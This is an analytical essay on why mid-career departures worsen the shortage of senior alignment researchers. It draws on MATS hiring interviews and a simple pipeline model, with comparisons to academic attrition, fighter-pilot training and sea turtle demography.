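# How mid-career exits compound the shortage of senior alignment researchers

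## Career stages in alignment research and the shortage of senior people

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when a system is pursuing other goals. It is a branch of AI safety, which also covers AI misuse, security and policy.

The field has many applicants but few people able to direct their work, so it matters when a researcher leaves. When someone leaves in their fourth year, the employer loses one worker. A few years later, the field also lacks the research lead (who sets a team's agenda) and mentor (who supervises newcomers) that person would have become.

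### The usual route

Most newcomers start with a fellowship, a few paid months in which they do a research project under a mentor. One of the largest programmes is MATS, which pairs fellows with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and many smaller organisations. Its summer 2026 programme offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and a research manager, who helps a fellow plan and make progress but doesn't necessarily direct the science. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about three quarters of fellows then stay on for another six months, sometimes twelve. AI companies have also started their own programmes. OpenAI, for example, scheduled a pilot safety fellowship from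 September 2026 to February 2027. Some people do several fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, shows 13 links between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 between GovAI and ERA, two governance programmes.

During a fellowship, the mentor supplies most of the judgement. In a first job, a junior researcher still works on an agenda that somebody else wrote, building the tooling, running the experiments and reporting the results, while a research lead decides which experiments get computing time. Training and first jobs together make up the early career, which lasts roughly two years.

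Mid-career begins when researchers start choosing their own problems, narrowing them to something they can finish, and dropping those that turn out badly. People in the field call this skill research taste. No credential certifies it, and outsiders find it hard to judge. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish a truly independent researcher from one who performs well only under close supervision. On a conventional timetable, this stage lasts about five years, so someone might lead others from about year seven. Many people move faster. The field is so young that, according to the course provider BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, few people have five or more years of direct experience in it, and a handful of well-known researchers were defining new areas of work while still very young.

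A senior researcher can choose problems and supervise others without being supervised. From then on, much of their output is other people's work, and the field begins to recover what it put into training them. Kidd has written that new researchers take a long time to produce, that many drop out along the way, and that training often requires an apprenticeship with one of the few available mentors, since some of what they teach is hard to write down. Someone who leaves in year four has already received much of that mentoring but has supervised hardly anyone.

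### Three kinds of departure

Colleagues use "she left" for events with quite different consequences.

An exit from the field means leaving alignment and AI safety work altogether, but the boundary can be unclear. In a 2024 analysis of its alumni, MATS listed three people who had ticked a box for working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Only one of them, who worked on the pretraining team at Anthropic (pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model), seems to have clearly left the field. Another described their job as "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and the third helped startups that aim to boost AI safety.

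A researcher who moves within the field changes employers but carries on with the same sort of work. The move can badly hurt the old employer, especially a small one, since most small safety organisations develop around one founder's ideas. The number of senior researchers in the field stays the same, and that number may even rise later if a mid-career researcher moves somewhere with better supervision.

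Other people stay in the field but stop mentoring, or never begin. Some roles at the leading AI companies consist of building safety techniques into production systems, and MATS's interviewees treated these as distinct from research roles. An alignment researcher who takes one may do more good than before but supervise no newcomers. Others become grantmakers or work alone on a grant. Researchers can also stop mentoring without changing jobs. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said Evan Hubinger was probably the strongest influence at MATS on fellows who want to found new lines of research, and added that Hubinger had no time to mentor in the coming programme.

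Of these departures, only leaving the field reliably shrinks the senior pool, immediately if the person is already senior and after a delay if the person is mid-career. A senior researcher who moves to a role without mentoring remains in the pool and could return to supervising next year, though newcomers go without that supervision in the meantime. The same move is riskier for a mid-career researcher, because people learn to supervise by doing it, and someone who never starts may not become fully senior.

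An employer's exit rate counts people who moved to another safety team as losses, even though they are still in the field. It also leaves out people who kept their jobs but stopped mentoring.

### The 2024 interviews

Most of the direct evidence for a shortage of senior people comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a forum user name), Jones and colleagues, reports the first round, held in the winter and spring of 2024. It consisted of 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts.

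They had set out to check a common claim in the field that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership. In a footnote they judged it somewhat accurate. It held mostly for mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership time, and even those employers often cared more about a candidate's people skills than about deep insight. Small organisations already had plenty of ideas from their founders and from senior advisers who joined early.

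The team sorted researchers into three types to describe what employers wanted. A Connector links theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments and so opens new lines of work; the team's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who moves quickly through an existing agenda, as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda do. An Amplifier knows enough of the research to be useful in it but is strongest at managing people and projects. The team often could not place experienced researchers in a single type.

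| Employer | Whom it wanted most in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Small safety organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Growing safety organisations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors |

On this evidence, the acute need in 2024 was for Iterators, and then for people to manage them. One reader of the post, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies the internal workings of models), objected that management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that its growth would probably stall without more managers. The MATS side replied that the two views are compatible. One manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team needs far fewer managers than Iterators but is hurt much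 more by lacking one. By the same rough estimate, if a manager accounts for about half of the team's output, one manager is worth two and a half to five ordinary hires, provided that the team could not have taken those people on otherwise.

Another reader made what is probably the best criticism of the exercise, that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built on its founder's ideas has no vacancy for a second founder, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many agenda-setters the field as a whole could use. The team conceded that it had deliberately avoided the question of new organisations.

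How much the field loses when someone leaves mid-career also depends on their type, because the types mature at different speeds. Iterators often contribute within months, and by year four a good one has completed many experiments, even if they then leave. Connectors take much longer. They need wide reading and years of argument with other researchers, most of whom have little time to spare, and the team wrote that inexperienced Connectors tend not to contribute much. A Connector who leaves in year four has therefore used a good deal of senior people's time and may have contributed almost nothing in return. Amplifiers are easier to find outside the field, because people learn management in ordinary jobs, although in 2024 too few were arriving to meet the demand.

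### The 2025 interviews

By the last quarter of 2025 the emphasis had shifted. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them team leads, programme leads or founders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most worked on the technical side, and governance roles came up in fewer interviews.

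Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, and more money does not raise that limit. Hiring faster than senior researchers can supervise overwhelms them, so organisations hire almost nobody who needs much supervision. They look for people who can set an agenda, work on their own and contribute straight away. Most of those people are already senior, and every organisation is looking for them. The juniors whom nobody has time to train do not get the years of practice they need to become senior.

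Kidd described the same problem on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that hiring managers have money and a clear need, and that they hire based on whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and can soon take on some of the management work. He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports, and said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20. The Anthropic team was then tripling in size each year.

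Scarce supervision also explains how these organisations choose people. A team that cannot spare anyone to correct a hiring mistake wants the best evidence it can get. Interviewees told MATS that the best evidence was having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They ranked this above credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave almost no weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant, but they valued the judgement of a known safety researcher whose standards they already understood. Fellowships matter in hiring because a mentor who has watched somebody work for three months can provide that judgement. Some interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation at the end, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would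 let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

The number of senior researchers therefore limits both how many juniors a team can train and how many can get the reference that gets them hired. Nobody in the interviews put it that way, but it follows from what they said. When a senior researcher leaves the field, the people who worked under them can still get a reference, but the researcher's knowledge of the field's current standards goes out of date. Juniors who would have come later never get that reference.

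The types of researchers that teams wanted had also started to shift. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experimental work. MATS said it had not formally checked whether the 2024 findings had held up, but that the types still seemed sound while the emphasis was changing.

### Many newcomers

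The shortage persists even though many people are trying to enter the field. Field-builders estimated in April 2026 that research fellowships would graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people over the year. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the programme became more selective with every round. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among those who finished the application. Kidd, citing another researcher's count, put the AI safety field's growth at about 25% a year. He put the growth in MATS applications at 40 to 70% a year, and guessed that the gap was due to a very high bar at the hiring organisations and too few founders.

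The figures on mentors are less clear evidence of a shortage. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, about three to one. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports around 120 fellows and around 100 mentors per cohort by 2026, when MATS had moved to three cohorts a year. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in 2022, but only 27% for the winter of 2026. If the problem were simply a lack of supervisors, it would be unlikely to reject nearly three quarters of those who applied.

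Two explanations could reconcile this with the interviews. One is that many of the volunteers fall short of what MATS counts as a good mentor. In that case good mentors are scarce, but people with a few years' experience who would like to supervise are less scarce than the talk of a shortage suggests. The other is that mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks, with a research manager sharing the load, is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years. Both are probably true in part. The second matters more here, because the years of supervision that turn a junior researcher into a senior one happen mostly in jobs, and the fellowships have expanded without a matching increase in jobs.

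Information about what fellows do afterwards comes mainly from the programmes themselves. MATS reports that about 80% of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded startups in the area. MATS is very selective, and its figures combine people who finished last year with people who finished four years ago, so they cannot show how many stay in the field through mid-career.

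### How much weight the evidence bears

MATS calls its 2025 work "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and the 2024 report is the same kind of work. Neither includes the number of unfilled senior posts, the number of juniors per senior, or how many interviewees named the lack of supervisors without prompting. The interviews are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the summaries against what people said. The change between the two rounds, from "somewhat accurate" to a major bottleneck, may have occurred because the number of juniors doubled faster than the number of seniors, or equally because a different interviewer talked to different people.

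The sources also overlap more than their number suggests. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026, identifies research management as a substantial bottleneck and calls for more mid-career professionals. It plausibly explains the shortage by noting that the role takes some familiarity with the research and real skill with people, while those who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. But the piece reports a conversation with Kidd, adding that other leaders say similar things. Kidd's podcast interview and both rounds of interviews come from MATS, which exists to train researchers and whose funding depends on a need for them. MATS may still be right, but agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

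BlueDot, a partly separate source, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They had the most trouble finding people who cared about AI risk and could own and lead work independently. Because they lacked candidates with long experience in the field, they were settling for people with a strong record elsewhere. BlueDot also trains newcomers, and its post ends by recommending its own course.

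The clearest contrary evidence is a 2025 survey of 38 heads of organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know AI as the profiles employers struggled most to find. Senior researchers were not on the list, and Barnes told readers that they did not need ten years' experience to contribute. However, the respondents ran varied organisations, many of which may employ no alignment researchers, and Barnes explicitly excluded technical research from the advice that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough to get hired. Barnes also published the results in a newsletter for job hunters, without the underlying counts. The survey is therefore good evidence that the shortage extends well beyond research, but only weak evidence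 that research is free of it.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* tallies the AI safety and security posts on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Research skills appear in 43% of them, and research combined with management in only 4%. Of the 349 leadership posts, 8.6% called for research. These figures are a poor measure of how often employers look for research leads because, as the analysis warns, organisations fill many senior posts in closed rounds and never advertise them. If trusted references decide senior hiring, as MATS's interviewees said, one would expect the board to miss those jobs.

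Employers who could hire but choose to wait create some of their own shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, but posts stayed open for months. A senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some candidates had heard employers say outright that they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Most of these jobs were in operations, policy or communications. The people who agreed to talk had often been rejected, so the account leans towards the applicants.

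MATS would answer that caution about hiring is a symptom of too little supervision, since a bad hire does more harm when no senior researcher has time to put it right. Faster hiring would relieve the shortage if caution were the cause, but if supervision is the limit, it would leave more juniors with less attention each. The supervision explanation is better supported for research posts, because it comes from the people doing the supervising. For other posts, the interview evidence points more towards caution.

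Internal headcount rules account for some of the shortage. A few of the larger organisations told MATS that these rules kept them from growing even though they had the capacity. Such employers are vacancy-limited, meaning that the number of posts caps their intake, so when a senior researcher leaves, someone already qualified may fill the post. In a mentor-limited team, the number of people able to supervise caps intake, so the same departure leaves fewer places for newcomers to train. MATS's interviewees described mentor-limited teams as more common, though MATS gave no count of either.

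## A model of the pipeline: why the losses compound

A small model shows how mid-career exits from a mentor-limited field reduce the number of newcomers the field can train years later. The model's inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured these rates for alignment research well enough to forecast with them. The results therefore show only how the quantities depend on each other and roughly how long the effects take.

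### One cohort

In this model, 100 researchers have finished their first jobs and are starting five mid-career years. Each year, a fraction q of those remaining leave the field, not counting people who only change employers. After five years, 100 × (1 − q)^5 remain and become senior researchers.

| Yearly exit rate from the field | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
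| 5% | 95 | 86 | 77 |
| 10% | 90 | 73 | 59 |
| 20% | 80 | 51 | 33 |

After one year, the groups with exit rates of 10% and 20% differ by only ten people, a gap that a manager could easily put down to chance. After five years, the group with the higher rate has little more than half as many people left as the other.

The length of the mid-career stage also matters. If researchers finished it in three years, as some do in this young field, the comparison would be 73 against 51. Over seven years it would be 48 against 21. Fast promotion therefore limits the damage from exits, provided that people promoted after three years can supervise others.

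### Seniors who train the next seniors

So far the 100 entrants have come from nowhere. In a mentor-limited field, their number depends on how many seniors were available to supervise them. Let S(t) be the number of senior researchers in year t, each of whom starts k newcomers a year. Seven years later, after two early-career and five mid-career years, a share p of those newcomers have become senior. Meanwhile a share x of the existing seniors leaves the field each year. Then:

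S(t + 1) = (1 − x) · S(t) + k · p · S(t − 6)

The first term counts the seniors who stay, and the second counts the people who started seven years earlier and became senior. For simplicity, we assume that nobody leaves during the two early years. Then p is the survival share from the cohort above, which is 0.59 at an exit rate of 10% and 0.33 at 20%.

Suppose each senior starts one newcomer a year (k = 1) and a tenth of seniors leave each year (x = 10%). If these rates hold long enough, the pool's growth rate settles at a constant g, which solves (1 + g)^6 · (g + x) = k · p.

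| Mid-career exit rate | Share who become senior (p) | Growth of the senior pool | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 18.3% a year | 4.1 years |
| 10% | 0.59 | 15.2% a year | 4.9 years |
| 20% | 0.33 | 9.3% a year | 7.8 years |

Kidd's figure of about 25% a year for the AI safety field is higher than any of these, but it covers the whole field, not just senior researchers. The equation also leaves out the experienced people a real field recruits from elsewhere.

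We can't tell much from long-run growth rates about how quickly a difference would appear. Suppose a field has 100 seniors and is growing at 15.2% a year when the mid-career exit rate jumps from 10% to 20% and stays there. People already in mid-career face the higher rate only for their remaining mid-career years. The right-hand column below shows this field. The middle column shows the same jump in exits, but with outside mentors keeping the number of newcomers as high as it would have been without the jump. The difference between these two columns is the effect of the feedback alone.

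| Years after the jump | Seniors if exits stay at 10% | Seniors at 20%, newcomers kept up by outsiders | Seniors at 20%, newcomers limited by the field's own seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 203 | 156 | 156 |
| 10 | 413 | 254 | 245 |
| 15 | 838 | 480 | 379 |
| 20 | 1,703 | 954 | 593 |

The feedback has no effect for the first seven years, because the newcomers whom the missing seniors would have trained could not yet have become senior themselves. It accounts for 9 of the roughly 170 missing seniors after ten years, and about a third of the shortfall after twenty. With outside mentors, the pool levels off at about 56% of the size it would have been without the jump. Without outside mentors, the proportion keeps falling, from 59% after ten years to 45% after fifteen and 35% after twenty.

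The losses compound much more in the second decade than in the first. Over five or ten years, higher mid-career exits do serious harm, but nearly all of it comes directly from fewer researchers staying long enough to become senior. A large compounding loss within five years would require a training period much shorter than seven years.

### Training more newcomers instead

Recruiting more newcomers could make up for a higher exit rate, but the same seniors would have to supervise them. If the exit rate is 20% instead of 10%, making up the difference takes 0.59 / 0.33, or 1.8 times as many newcomers. A senior who takes on one newcomer a year and supervises each closely for two years has two juniors at a time. With 1.8 times the intake, that senior would have an average of 3.6.

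Departures do free up some of a mentor's time. At an exit rate of 10%, the average newcomer spends 6.1 years in the field before leaving or becoming senior, against 5.4 years at 20%. If seniors are limited by how many people they can supervise at once, rather than how many they can take on each year, the higher exit rate leaves room for about 14% more newcomers, far short of the 80% needed.

The best evidence on whether crowding also makes juniors more likely to leave comes from academic science. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) combined a crowd-sourced family tree of mentors and trainees with publication records for about 310,000 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. A trainee's group size was the number of people the same mentor had trained within five years either side of the trainee's graduation. Groups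 in the top quarter for their year counted as big, and those in the bottom quarter as small. Trainees "survived" if they trained at least one person of their own within 25 years. This measure fits the question here unusually well because it counts a scientist who publishes for decades but never supervises anyone as a loss.

In all three sciences, trainees from large groups survived less often than those from small groups from about the middle of the twentieth century onwards. In physics, 61% of trainees from small groups survived in 1990, against 33% from large groups, according to *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* in Physics World. These shares happen to be close to the two in the worked example.

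The difference remained when the team compared trainees with similar records and mentors, and belonging to a big group was still the strongest predictor of dropping out. Trainees of more productive mentors also dropped out more often. In big groups, trainees who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, but small groups showed no such difference. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that competition for the mentor's time was the cause. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if busy mentors chose to write papers with the trainees who already looked most likely to stay. The data cover only formal mentoring and count a physicist who left for a good job in industry as a dropout.

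A similar crowding effect in alignment research would cancel most of the benefit of starting more newcomers. If starting 1.8 times as many cut each one's chance of becoming senior by a third, the senior pool would grow at about 11% a year, up from 9.3% but still well below the 15.2% growth rate it lost.

The same data also support an argument for bigger groups. The field's supply of seniors depends on how many future mentors each senior produces, which is the survival rate multiplied by the size of the group. A mentor who trains fifteen people, a third of whom survive, produces five mentors, while one who trains five people at a 61% survival rate produces about three. Xing and colleagues also found that survivors from big groups later had more trainees and more citations than survivors from small ones. Crowding may therefore enlarge the senior pool, but it would also mean that more people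 spend years training for a career they don't get.

US Air Force fighter squadrons are the clearest case of a workforce reaching its mentoring limit. An air force can hardly hire experienced fighter pilots from outside, so it has to train its own. *Estimating the Operational Training Needs of Air Force Fighter Squadrons* (Bigelow, Taylor and colleagues, 2003) describes how less experienced pilots learn combat skills by flying training sorties under senior pilots. The Air Force had cut squadrons and funding for sorties while experienced pilots were retiring or resigning. Squadrons then struggled to take in new pilots on time, and their average experience fell. Because these three changes happened at once, it is unclear from this case how much of the decline came from the departures.

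Two decades later, RAND (2024) described the same difficulty at a time when senior leaders were pushing for a dramatic increase in the number of new pilots. The squadrons had too few experienced pilots and instructors to train them, a condition the Air Force calls over-absorption. According to a study summary carried by DefenceTalk, when a unit takes in too many newcomers, each flies fewer sorties a month, the unit's average experience falls, and it becomes difficult or impossible for a new pilot to become experienced within a first three-year tour. The study recommended cutting the number of new pilots entering fighter units, eventually to below 200 a year, even though the service was short of pilots.

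Fighter squadrons need aircraft and fuel as well as instructors to fly sorties, a physical limit that research teams don't have, but overcrowding affects newcomers in both. In the worked example, p stays fixed however many people each senior supervises, whereas in an overcrowded squadron newcomers also take longer to become experienced. If overloaded alignment teams took nine years instead of seven to produce a senior researcher, the pool would grow more slowly even if no more people left.

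### What one prevented exit is worth

The model can also be used to estimate the value of keeping one person who would otherwise have left. A senior researcher can start training newcomers at once, while someone in their first year might never become senior and would need six years to get there. The delay matters because, in a pool that grows by 15.2% a year, an extra senior who arrives in three years adds only about 65% as much to the later pool as one who is there today.

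| Exit prevented at the end of | Chance of becoming senior | Years until senior | Value compared with a current senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 59% | 6 | 0.25 |
| Year 4 | 73% | 3 | 0.48 |
| Year 8 | already senior | 0 | 1 |

At the 10% exit rate, keeping one person in year 4 does as much for the future pool as keeping 1.9 people in year 1. The model probably overstates the value of keeping someone in year 1, because a mentor who loses someone after a few months can often give the place to another applicant. By year 4, the person leaving has received years of supervision, and a replacement who starts from the beginning will become senior four years later than the person who left would have.

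Preventing one senior exit does more good than preventing one mid-career exit. The case for concentrating on mid-career researchers rests on how many of them there are. In steady growth, the worked example has about 2.4 mid-career researchers for every senior one, and each of them faces the exit rate five times before becoming senior. Cutting the mid-career exit rate by one percentage point raises the pool's annual growth rate by about 0.6 points, while the same cut in the senior exit rate raises it by about 0.4. An organisation that can persuade only one person to stay therefore does more good by keeping a senior researcher, but a policy that slightly improves retention across a whole career stage does more good in mid-career.

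Ecologists found the same thing about the loggerhead sea turtle, which takes many years to mature. Fishing nets kill many large juveniles. *Predicting the Impact of Turtle Excluder Devices on Loggerhead Sea Turtle Populations* (Crowder, Crouse and colleagues, 1994) divides the turtle's life into five stages and finds that the survival of large juveniles had the greatest effect on population growth, followed by that of small juveniles. Survival within a stage mattered more than how fast turtles moved to the next stage or how many eggs they laid. The textbook chapter *Structured demography* concludes that saving eggs and hatchlings was not enough, and that the nets needed an escape hatch so that large turtles survived.

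The parallel is purely mathematical and doesn't explain why researchers leave. But it shows that the result holds generally for populations whose members go through a long, risky stage just before they start to reproduce. Growth in such a population depends heavily on survival through that stage, and adding more young can be a poor substitute for improving it.

### Fields where posts are fixed

All of this changes in a vacancy-limited field, where somebody who has been waiting takes a departing senior's post.

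*A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematics in the United States into undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) and faculty. It calculates student numbers from degree counts for 1970 to 2020, then simulates the postdocs and faculty. Each year 3% of faculty leave and the same number of positions open. The number of people hired is the number of vacancies or the number of candidates, whichever is smaller. As long as there are enough candidates, everyone who leaves is replaced and the faculty stays the same size. A faculty of 4,000 would hire 120 people a year whether 200 candidates applied or 2,000.

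The team compared this with a version in which hiring had no cap. Without the cap, more degrees led to more faculty, and the difference widened over time. With the cap, more degrees led mainly to more postdocs and more candidates per opening. The lower the faculty exit rate, the more postdocs there were per faculty member and the earlier the congestion began. In a field with capped hiring, a senior's departure helps the people below, and a postdoc's departure leaves fewer candidates for each opening.

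The team's hiring rule caps faculty numbers, so their lack of growth is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The simulations do show where the surplus collects and how early. The team took its rates from published surveys or assumed them, and did not test the postdoc and faculty numbers against independent workforce data. One of its sensitivity tests also complicates the contrast with mentor-limited fields. When postdocs left at a higher rate, the queue shrank, but so did the eventual number of faculty. Under the capped rule, that can happen only in years with fewer candidates than vacancies. Mid-career exits therefore leave the senior pool unharmed only while enough qualified people are waiting to fill vacancies.

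An older and simpler calculation measures how long such queues can get. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson, 2013) applies the basic reproductive number, R0, to professors. In epidemiology, R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects in a population with no immunity. For professors, it is the average number of new PhDs each one graduates over a career, which was 7.8 in US engineering. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those graduates can take the professor's place, so 12.8% of engineering PhDs can get an academic post.

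Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the exercise for 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's PhD graduates by the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty and multiplied by an assumed career of 20 years. The average was 8.1 PhD graduates per faculty member over a career. The implied chance of a faculty post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and then levelled off. Estimates for single disciplines ran from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, but part of that spread comes from how universities label their departments. Merging the civil and environmental categories gave 6.3. Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014), in *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences*, estimated a similar ratio for the biomedical sciences, with one tenure-track post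 for every 6.3 PhD graduates.

The worked example also has a high R0. A senior who has a 10% chance of leaving each year stays ten years on average and so takes on about ten newcomers, of whom 5.9 become senior at the lower mid-career exit rate and 3.3 at the higher one. In engineering, most of a professor's surplus graduates have to find other work because posts don't multiply along with people. In the worked example, the surplus makes the field grow because employers create a post for everyone who becomes able to lead.

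Most real fields have some of each. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, modelled faculty openings as the sum of posts that departing faculty vacate and posts that universities add as they expand. A fixed number of posts can also create a shortage of mentoring. Petersen, Pavlidis and Semendeferi (2014), in *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science*, found that over four decades of US science the number of graduate students grew by about 2.2% a year and postdocs by 3.7%, while the ratio of faculty to postdocs fell steeply. They argued that mentors consequently have less time for each trainee. They inferred this from headcounts rather than measuring mentors' time, but Xing and colleagues' survival figures are consistent with their argument.

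### Which kind of field alignment research is

Some observations would help tell the two cases apart.

| What to look at | If mentors are the limit | If posts are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring in the year after a senior leaves | Falls | Stays about the same |
| The departed senior's post | Stays empty for a long time, or the team shrinks | Someone qualified fills it quickly |
| The wait for promotion among people able to lead | Short | Gets longer every year |
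| Extra money for junior salaries | Adds few people | Adds people quickly |
| Mid-career researchers per senior | Roughly steady | Rises |

Junior hiring after a senior leaves is the most informative of these, and any employer with a few years of staff records could check it. The other rows are easier to misread. A post can stay empty because managers are too cautious to fill it, and a team with spare mentors may still turn down money if it doubts the applicants.

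MATS Research's interviews mostly fit the mentor-limited column. So does the youth of some team leaders, which suggests that people able to lead do not wait long to do so. But MATS rejects most would-be mentors, and some employers leave posts open despite good applicants, as one would expect if the number of posts or employers' caution limited hiring for at least some roles.

The effect of a departure probably differs by employer, and even by job within one employer. At a nonprofit with two senior researchers, one departure can halve the number of juniors it can train. A large company limited by headcount can advertise the same post and fill it. MATS Research also found that AI companies largely use their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, for the jobs that build safety techniques into products. When one of these engineers leaves, the company can usually promote or transfer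 another, and the field's supply of research mentors barely changes.

When a large company quickly replaces a senior researcher, the loss may only have moved to an employer less able to replace people. If the company hires from a small nonprofit, the nonprofit now has the vacancy and may have nobody to fill it. The field loses little from a departure only if the chain of moves ends with somebody who was ready to lead but had no chance to, such as a mid-career researcher held back by a headcount rule. Finding out whether that happens would require following the vacancies from one employer to the next. Looking only at the first employer would make the field seem more vacancy-limited than it is.

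### What compounding depends on

The strongest assumption is that mentors' capacity is fixed. If seniors had time to spare, or if research managers could take over enough of the supervision, each senior could take on 1.8 newcomers a year instead of one, and the senior pool would eventually grow at 15.2% a year again. But the extra newcomers would take seven years to become senior, and nothing would make up for the people lost from cohorts already in training when exits rose. Even if the extra intake began at once, the pool would stay about 18% smaller than if exits had remained at 10%. If something else, such as funding, sets the number of newcomers, mid-career exits still shrink the senior pool, but the loss levels off.

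The equation also leaves out people who enter at the senior level. To raise growth from 9.3% back to 15.2% through these entrants alone, the field would need to bring in outsiders numbering about 11% of its senior pool every year, and they would have to supervise as well as the people they replaced.

The losses also compound only over a long enough horizon. If it takes seven years to become senior, the feedback from mid-career exits doesn't reduce the number of newly trained seniors until the eighth year. For someone who expects AI systems to take over most alignment research before then, only the direct loss matters, which in the worked example is already 23% of the senior pool after five years.

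Finally, the model assumes that leavers are as capable as those who stay. If half of the extra people who leave at the higher exit rate would never have become competent supervisors, the two cohorts would have 46 and 33 competent seniors, not 59 and 33, and 1.4 times the intake would make up the difference. But it is just as easy to imagine that the researchers with the best offers from outside the field would have made the best mentors. If they leave first, a count of seniors understates the loss.

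## Workforce records and surveys: how many leave mid-career, and where they go

The worked example used exit rates of 5%, 10% and 20% because nobody has measured the actual rate. Related records can narrow that range. Several teams have tracked large groups of scientists through their publications, MATS has surveyed its former fellows, and two data companies have counted arrivals and departures at the large AI companies. None of these sources counts exits from alignment research specifically, so each needs some correction before it applies to mid-career exits.

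### Scientists who stop publishing

Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, followed 142,776 scientists from 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000. The scientists worked in 16 disciplines across science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. They counted a scientist as leaving science in the year after their last publication. About 30% had left after five years and 48% after ten.

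If 70% of researchers are still publishing after five years, the yearly exit rate is 1 − 0.70^(1/5), or 6.9%. Of those still publishing, 74% were still publishing five years later, which gives 5.8% a year. Kwiek and Szymula round their results to a third leaving within five years and half within ten. Using those fractions gives yearly rates of 7.8% and 5.6%, which exaggerates the drop between the two periods.

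Fewer people therefore stopped publishing in the later years, about 25,600 in the second five compared with 42,800 in the first five. But in the worked example, keeping somebody in year 4 added 1.9 times as much to the future senior pool as keeping somebody in year 1. At that ratio, the later exits reduced that pool slightly more than the earlier ones, although there were 40% fewer of them. The ratio won't transfer exactly, since most scientists take longer than seven years to run a group of their own.

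For people who began publishing in 2010, the later years were no safer.

| First published in | Scientists | Still publishing after 5 years | Yearly exit rate, years 1 to 5 | Yearly exit rate, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 142,776 | 70% | 6.9% | 5.8% (years 6 to 10) |
| 2010 | 232,843 | 64% | 8.7% | 9.9% (years 6 to 9) |

In Kwiek and Szymula's table, the 2010 group's raw exit rate rises from 9.3% in year 6 to 10.7% in year 9, although they describe the risk as peaking in year 6, based on a smoothed curve. Some of the rise is probably an artefact, because someone who last published in 2018 had only four years to reappear before the data ended, so a long break looks like an exit. The 2000 group's rate also rises in the same calendar years, from 4.8% in 2015 to 7.2% in 2019. The artefact doesn't explain everything, though, because the groups already differed well before the end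 of the data. Between the third and seventh years, the older group's yearly rate fell from 8.0% to 6.0%, while the younger group's stayed between 9.2% and 9.7%.

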